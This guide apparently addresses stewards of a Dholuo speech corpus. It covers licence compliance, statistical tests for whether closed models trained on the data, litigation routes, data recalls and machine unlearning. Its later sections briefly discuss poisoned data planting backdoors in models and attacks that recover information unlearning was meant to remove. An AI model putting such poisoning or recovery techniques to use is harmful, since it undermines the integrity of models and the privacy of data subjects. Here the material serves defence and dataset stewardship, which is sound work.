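Many developers break a licence without knowing what it was. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba examined 249 African language projects at the University of Pretoria in 2026. They scored 37% as high risk and more than half as medium risk, leaving fewer than 13% at low risk. Unclear permissions, ambiguous licences and missing legal justifications often appeared together. The scores reflect poor paperwork and don't show that anyone has broken a licence, but a steward with poor records will struggle to prove a breach.

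The best predictors of clear licensing were a project's funding source and whether it had commercial plans; its authors' home country made little difference. This suggests funders could fix much of the problem by withholding the final grant payment until the licence and permissions are in order.

Hosting sites also introduce licensing errors. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). On popular hosting sites, they found more than 70% of licences missing and error rates above 50%. The mistakes often made a licence look more permissive than its author intended, so a company that checked the label could still use data licensed only for non-commercial use in a product.

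More licence terms disappear as people build on each other's work. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models to applications. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer dropped restrictive terms and released the result under a permissive licence, which requires little more than keeping a notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt and colleagues examined whether developers keep the notices that permissive licences require. Even where the original notices were complete, only about 28% of models kept their datasets' notices, and about 6% of applications kept their models' notices.

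For a corpus like AfriVoices-KE, whose licence requires credit, a missing attribution notice is the most likely breach and one of the easiest to find. A steward can search hosting sites a few times a year for the corpus's name and some of its file names. The steward should include the licence in every download as well as on the web page, because people often copy the files without the page. Most developers who omit the credit will probably add it if asked politely.

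### Proving what a closed model learned from

The most common obstacle is that outsiders can't see what a closed model trained on, as the publisher in *Like Company* found. Disclosure rules offer limited help. The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary needn't list every small dataset. The rule also doesn't cover every model, and the European Commission's guidelines give one that only transcribes speech as an example. When disclosure falls short, the remaining option is to run statistical tests on the model itself.

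*Membership inference* tests whether a model was trained on a particular item. Models tend to make slightly smaller errors on items they were trained on, so the tester compares the model's error on the suspected item with its errors on items that can't have been in the training data. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random training item above a random outside one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

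Membership inference tests score poorly on language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that most tests barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older text with newer text, which a test can distinguish even if the model trained on neither. Hayes and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), trained many comparison models, which needs much more computation, but their scores stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings.

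Some results for speech are better. In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao and colleagues (2021) tested whether a speech recogniser had trained on a particular person's voice, using only the recogniser's transcripts. They report more than 80% accuracy in a trial on Apple's Siri. That is impressive for a closed system, but a test that could be wrong almost one time in five would be weak evidence in court.

*Dataset inference* combines weak signals from many items to test whether a model was trained on a dataset. The tester needs unreleased recordings from the same source as the released ones, and checks whether the model does better on the released set. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues identified which parts of a large text collection some open models had trained on, with no false positives. Their method uses the model's probabilities, which many closed services don't reveal.

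Small datasets make this difficult. Suppose the average score for recordings the model trained on differs from the average for unseen ones by *d* standard deviations. To put the expected difference *z* standard errors above zero, the tester needs this many clips in each set:

*n* = 2(*z* / *d*)²

If *d* is 0.05 and *z* is 3, *n* is 7,200. At DhoNam's average of about seven seconds per clip, that is 14 hours of speech that the steward could never release. A steward with 50 hours would have to hold back more than a quarter of its corpus. It would actually need to hold back more than 14 hours, because clips from the same speaker resemble each other and so aren't independent evidence. The signal is also likely to be faint in a large model, since 50 hours would be 0.007% of the audio that Whisper trained on.

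More fundamentally, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a convincing test needs a known false alarm rate. Finding that rate requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had never seen the data, and nobody outside the company can train that model. The paper recommends planting random markers in the data before release, because the tester then knows how often a match would occur by chance.

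Planted text has mainly been detectable when it is repeated many times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues hid invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Long sequences repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, while shorter ones repeated 100 times were undetectable. *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) reports that random strings in a much larger model's training data could be detected if they occurred at least 90 times. A 50-hour corpus has about 25,700 clips, so repeating one sentence 1,000 times would take up almost 4% of the clips, and a developer who removed duplicates would delete most of the copies.

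A speech corpus could use invented names instead. The steward makes up 20 village names, each with two plausible spellings, and flips a coin to choose which spelling the corpus uses. Several speakers then record sentences containing the names. Later, the steward runs the suspected model on new, private recordings of the names. A model that never trained on the corpus should produce the chosen spelling about half the time.

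| Names that match the steward's spelling | Chance of at least this many without training on the corpus |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% |

If the steward requires 16 matches, it will wrongly accuse a developer less than 1% of the time, but it could easily miss a real breach. The test would catch a breach 96% of the time if the model had learned 80% of the spellings and guessed the rest, but only 24% of the time if it had learned 40%. Nobody seems to have tried this on a speech recogniser, so it is hard to say how many clips of each name a model would need.

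The invented place names are a harmless form of data poisoning, so honest users should know about them. The steward can disclose in the documentation that the corpus contains a few, without listing them. If access is gated, the steward could also give each downloader a different set of spellings, which would help to show whose copy had leaked.

### A closed model and 50 hours of speech

Suppose a steward in Kenya shares 50 hours of Dholuo speech through a request form, and the terms require a fee for commercial use. An American company launches a paid transcription service whose weights are secret. The service spells 17 of the 20 invented names the steward's way, which would happen by chance about once in 780 tries. No one from the company appears in the access log.

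The steward now has good evidence that its data reached the model, but little evidence of how it got there. A contractor may have downloaded it, or the company may have found a copy on another website. A contract claim looks weak until the steward can connect the company to someone who accepted the terms. The remaining option is a copyright claim over the recordings, and the company will argue fair use.

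An American court can order a company to disclose its training data, but only after the steward has sued and made a plausible case. As a guess, the steward might have an 80% chance of showing that it owns the recordings, a 70% chance of proving the use and a 40% chance of defeating the fair use defence. If these are independent, its chance of winning is about 22%. If the court would award the missing licence fee of $20,000, the claim is worth about $4,500 on average. A case that costs $300,000 would need an award of more than $1.3 million to break even on average.

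American law also allows awards that don't depend on the actual loss, up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, and sometimes lawyers' fees. A foreign steward generally qualifies only if it registered the work in the United States before the infringement. Registration is cheap, so a steward that expects commercial interest should register soon after release. A court would probably count the whole corpus as one work, and even the maximum award would be worth only about $34,000 on average here. The lawsuit makes sense if a law clinic takes it for free, or if several stewards share the cost to get a ruling they can all use.

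A lawsuit could also take years. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the 2026 decision, which came after ROSS had closed, settled only two questions in the case.

| Route | What the steward needs | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | A right, proof of use, and an answer to fair use | Money, disclosure of training data, an order to stop | Costs far more than a small corpus is likely to recover |
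| Complaint to the host | Signs that a registered user broke the terms | A closed account and a demand to delete the files | The host doesn't control the company's model |
| Funder's condition | A clause already in the developer's grant | Payment withheld until the developer explains its data | Useless against a company that needs no grant |
| Publicity | Evidence that ordinary people can understand | A credit, a fee or a negotiation | The company can ignore it |

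The steward should first write to the company with its evidence and offer to settle, for example if the company buys a licence at the normal price or provides free transcription for Dholuo speakers. The company may not know what its contractor did, and $20,000 is much less than its lawyers would charge to fight the claim. A speaker whose voice the service had copied might have a separate claim under data protection law.

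If the company doesn't answer, complaining to the host takes very little effort. This is most useful when someone has publicly re-uploaded the corpus, because the host can remove the copy. In this case, the host might identify the downloader, but the complaint won't change the model.

A funder can ask a grantee where its data came from and withhold money until it answers, without needing proof that would satisfy a judge. Withholding a grant wouldn't trouble a rich American company, but pressure from its customers might. If a Kenyan ministry or bank plans to buy the company's service, the steward can ask it to demand a provenance record for the Dholuo data before signing. Losing one large customer could cost the company much more than the fee.

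Publicity is quick and cheap, but its results are mixed. Te Hiku's criticism of Whisper brought press coverage, but later versions of the model still transcribe Māori. A company that sells mainly to Dholuo speakers would have more reason to care what they think. The steward should publish the test and its result, "17 of our 20 invented names", without directly accusing the company of theft, because an accusation could lead to a defamation suit that the steward can't afford.

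## Withdrawing or correcting data after release

A steward may need to recall data even from users who have followed the licence. If a speaker withdraws, the steward knows which clips to remove, and the rest of the corpus can stay online. If a release turns out to contain poisoned or unlawful material, the steward may not yet know which clips are affected, so it should stop all downloads before it investigates. A community may withdraw a type of material, such as recordings of one ceremony, which the steward can find only if it has labelled clips by subject as well as by speaker.

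The steward's control shrinks as the data moves away from the master copy.

| Where the data is | What the steward can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Master copy and backups | Delete the clips | Backups may take weeks to expire |
| Past versions on the steward's host | Replace them with versions that omit the clips | People have already downloaded the old ones |
| Copies held by registered users | Require deletion if the contract provides for it, and otherwise ask | The steward can't check their computers |
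| Mirrors on other websites | Ask the website to remove them | An open licence may allow the mirror |
| Derived datasets | Ask their makers to remove the clips | The steward may not know that they exist |
| Trained models | Ask for retraining or a block on certain outputs | Developers may refuse, and outsiders can't inspect a closed model |

### Why an open licence can't be taken back

A steward can stop offering a corpus under CC0 or CC BY at any time, but people who already have it can keep using and sharing it. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes the licences, says in its guidance that a user loses a CC BY licence only by breaking its conditions, and that this doesn't affect other users. Under CC0, the steward gives up its rights "irrevocably and unconditionally", and where CC0 acts only as a licence, that licence is irrevocable too. Developers can therefore build on a dataset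 without worrying that the owner will withdraw permission.

A steward can license only the rights it holds. If it released a radio station's recordings under CC BY without permission, the licence gave users no right to copy them, and the station can still object. Creative Commons also notes that CC0 doesn't affect other people's privacy or publicity rights. A speaker may therefore have a claim under data protection law against someone with a valid copyright licence. Under EU law, an organisation that has published personal data and has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the erasure request. Kenya's data protection act contains a similar duty. Both laws have exceptions, including some for research.

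A contract with identified users can require deletion. Mozilla Data Collective's 2025 terms don't require users to delete data when a contributor withdraws, so an uploader that wants this requirement has to write it into its own licence. For example, the licence could require users, within 30 days of a notice, to delete the listed clips, leave them out of future training, forward the notice to anyone they shared the data with, and confirm in writing. The steward shouldn't attach such a clause to data that it also offers under CC BY, because a user could rely on CC BY and ignore the clause.

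### Datasets that stayed in use

The best-known failed recalls involve pictures of people. In April 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, and researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, camera footage from their campus. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked at a sample of about 20% of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. In the sampled papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, counting derivatives. If the samples were typical, the totals were about 270 and 370.

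After the MS-Celeb-1M image dataset was withdrawn, people could still download it from two archives, and five derived datasets contained its original images. Twenty online repositories offered models trained on it. Taking down the official website also removed the licence, which made its ban on redistribution harder to find.

Neither Microsoft nor the DukeMTMC team clearly told people to stop using its data. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. In *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post for CITP, a Princeton research centre, Narayanan adds that creators of prominent datasets have had no way to notify the people who downloaded them.

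Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects using it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But the later count came from an ordinary web search, which could easily have missed some projects, and face recognition researchers may simply have moved on to newer data.

LAION handled its recall much better. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, its list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, included 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset down and urged everyone to delete it or remove the links. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a new version without 2,236 suspect links, many of them probably dead. Child protection groups had supplied hashes of known images, so LAION could find matches without opening any images.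 This was possible only because LAION had already calculated hashes for its own dataset to defend against the poisoning attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

LAION couldn't publish a list of the suspect links, since that would have directed people to the images. Instead, users could compare the old and new versions and delete everything missing from the new one. LAION had also removed about 65 million other entries as a precaution, so only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries was a suspect link. Users have to give their affiliation on a form to access the new version. LAION doesn't report how many people cleaned or deleted their old copies, and releasing a new version doesn't change models that developers have already trained.

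In a more recent study of text, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked a legal training dataset for 2,082 errors that the EU had officially corrected and found that 95.5% were still there. Gracia also found about 12,200 retracted papers in a collection of scientific papers, and for 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia co-founded a company that sells tools in this field, and an AI model did most of the checking, but the results fit what happened to the image datasets.

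Gracia also gave five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages. The models chose the correct one only 53% of the time. When each passage carried a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels were in the prompt, not in training data, so this doesn't show that labelled training data would work as well. The result is still a good reason to put corrections in the data files, where they can be copied along with the data, and not only on a web page.

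### Taking data out of a trained model

Deleting a clip doesn't change a model already trained on it. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, which summarises a talk about Mozilla Data Collective, concludes that individuals have "no realistic way" to remove their data from models. That is mostly true of large commercial models but too pessimistic about small ones.

The surest way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. This takes little computation if the developer fine-tuned an existing model on a small corpus, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, but a great deal if the data was used to build the original model. Developers can reduce the computation by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber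 Defense* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

*Machine unlearning* adjusts a finished model to try to match one retrained without the withdrawn data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on an English speech recogniser trained on 100 speakers, treating five of them as having withdrawn. It measured how well a membership test could recognise these five from clips not used to train the model. A good method should score about the same as retraining without them.

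| Model | Membership test score for the five speakers | Word error rate for the five speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 8.90% |
| Retrained without them | 52.7% | 11.05% |
| Original, trained further on the other 95 | 60.5% | 8.58% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.4% | 99.61% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 52.6% | 9.55% |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the model do worse on the withdrawn material. It made the recogniser useless for the people who had withdrawn, but their participation could still be detected. Ok and colleagues instead targeted the layer where the speakers' identities left the clearest trace, and their results came very close to those of retraining. The test was small and used clear, read English, so it is unclear whether the method would work on phone recordings in Dholuo. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*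 (2026) cites earlier work that found speech much harder to unlearn than text.

Even proper retraining raised the error rate for the speakers who had withdrawn. A single person who withdrew might not notice the difference, but if most speakers of a minority dialect withdrew, the next model would probably make more errors on that dialect.

Unlearning can also hide information without removing it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a language model to memorise details of 400 fictional people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. One method made the correct answers very unlikely, so the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes the model was meant to forget by choosing the least likely letter or digit at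 each step.

This attack needs the model's internal probabilities, which anyone can get from a model with downloadable weights. A memorised postcode is also harder to erase than one voice among thousands. Still, a developer who shows that a model no longer gives an answer has only weak evidence that the information is gone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing the model isn't enough if the wider system keeps the data elsewhere, such as in a searchable store, or if later updates could bring it back.

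A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs, for example by blocking any voice that resembles a particular speaker. This is quick and works reasonably well as a stopgap for an online service, but it is nearly useless for a model that people can download, since they can run it without the filter.

With poisoned data, retraining works only if the steward finds enough of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any poison left in the data can plant the backdoor again. Removing most of it might still be enough, since Souly and colleagues' attack failed with only 100 poisoned documents. But a steward that has found 150 can't know whether 100 or 1,000 remain, so it should remove everything from the same contributor. Unlearning is no safer, since *MUBox* (2025) reports that the success of unlearning at removing poison from image models varied greatly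 with the type of attack.

### A recall procedure

Most of the work has to happen before anyone asks for a recall.

1. Give each clip a permanent random identifier, and ask users to keep it in anything they derive from the corpus. Store the list that links identifiers to speakers separately.
2. Number every release and keep a list of its identifiers and hashes.
3. Record who downloads each version, with an email address that will still work after a student graduates.
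4. When a recall starts, delete the clips from the master copy and replace the affected releases. Leave the dataset's page online with its licence and a clear statement of what users must stop using.
5. Send every downloader a notice that identifies the clips, gives the general reason, links to the new version and explains what to do about trained models.
6. Set a deadline. Thirty days is reasonable for a withdrawal, but users should stop training on poisoned data immediately.
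7. Keep a public log of each recall's date, the versions affected, the number of clips and how many users have replied.

The same notice works for corrections, except that users replace a transcript instead of deleting a clip. When clips are poisoned, the log should list their identifiers so that people with unofficial copies can remove them too. But when a speaker withdraws, a public list would show strangers which recordings that person wanted to hide. LAION hid its removals among millions of other discarded items, but a small pool can't spare that many. The steward can send the identifiers only to registered users and combine the withdrawal with routine removals, but someone who compares the old and new versions may still work out which clips belonged to the speaker.

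### One withdrawal after 400 downloads

Suppose Achieng, the farmer who recorded 130 clips in Dholuo, asks to withdraw. Her two hours of recordings make up 4% of a 50-hour corpus, which the steward shares under a contract with the 30-day deletion clause. The access log shows 400 downloads by 320 accounts, because some users took several versions. Developers have also trained two speech recognisers on the corpus.

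Achieng gives the steward her private code. Within a week, the steward finds and deletes her clips and releases a new version. It then writes to all 320 accounts. A month later, the replies look like this.

| Response | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Confirmed that they deleted the clips | 190 |
| No longer had the corpus | 40 |
| Did not reply | 60 |
| Email address no longer worked | 30 |

The steward has answers for 72% of the accounts, though it can't verify them. It suspends downloads of new versions for the other 90 and tries to reach those users another way. At ten minutes per account, this follow-up takes 15 hours for one request, so a small team might follow up only with the organisations most likely to share or sell the data.

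One of the models is a small recogniser that a university fine-tuned on this corpus alone and released for download. If the fine-tuning took eight hours on a machine that rents for $3 an hour, repeating it would cost $24, plus some staff time for testing. The university should repeat the fine-tuning and replace the public version, although people who downloaded the old model might keep it.

The other is a company's closed recogniser, trained on 5,000 hours of speech, of which Achieng's clips are 0.04%. The contract requires the company to leave her clips out of future training but not to rebuild the current model, and pressing for a rebuild would be a poor use of the steward's influence. The recogniser produces only text, so it can't speak in her voice. If the company used her clips to build a synthetic voice, which she never allowed, the steward should demand that it withdraw the product.

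Under a CC BY license, the steward could have made the same changes to its own copy and sent the same notice, but users would not have had to comply unless data protection law required it.

Finally, the steward tells Achieng what it deleted, how many users haven't replied and what will happen to each model. She keeps the 4,000 shillings, because a speaker who had to repay the money might not be able to afford to withdraw.
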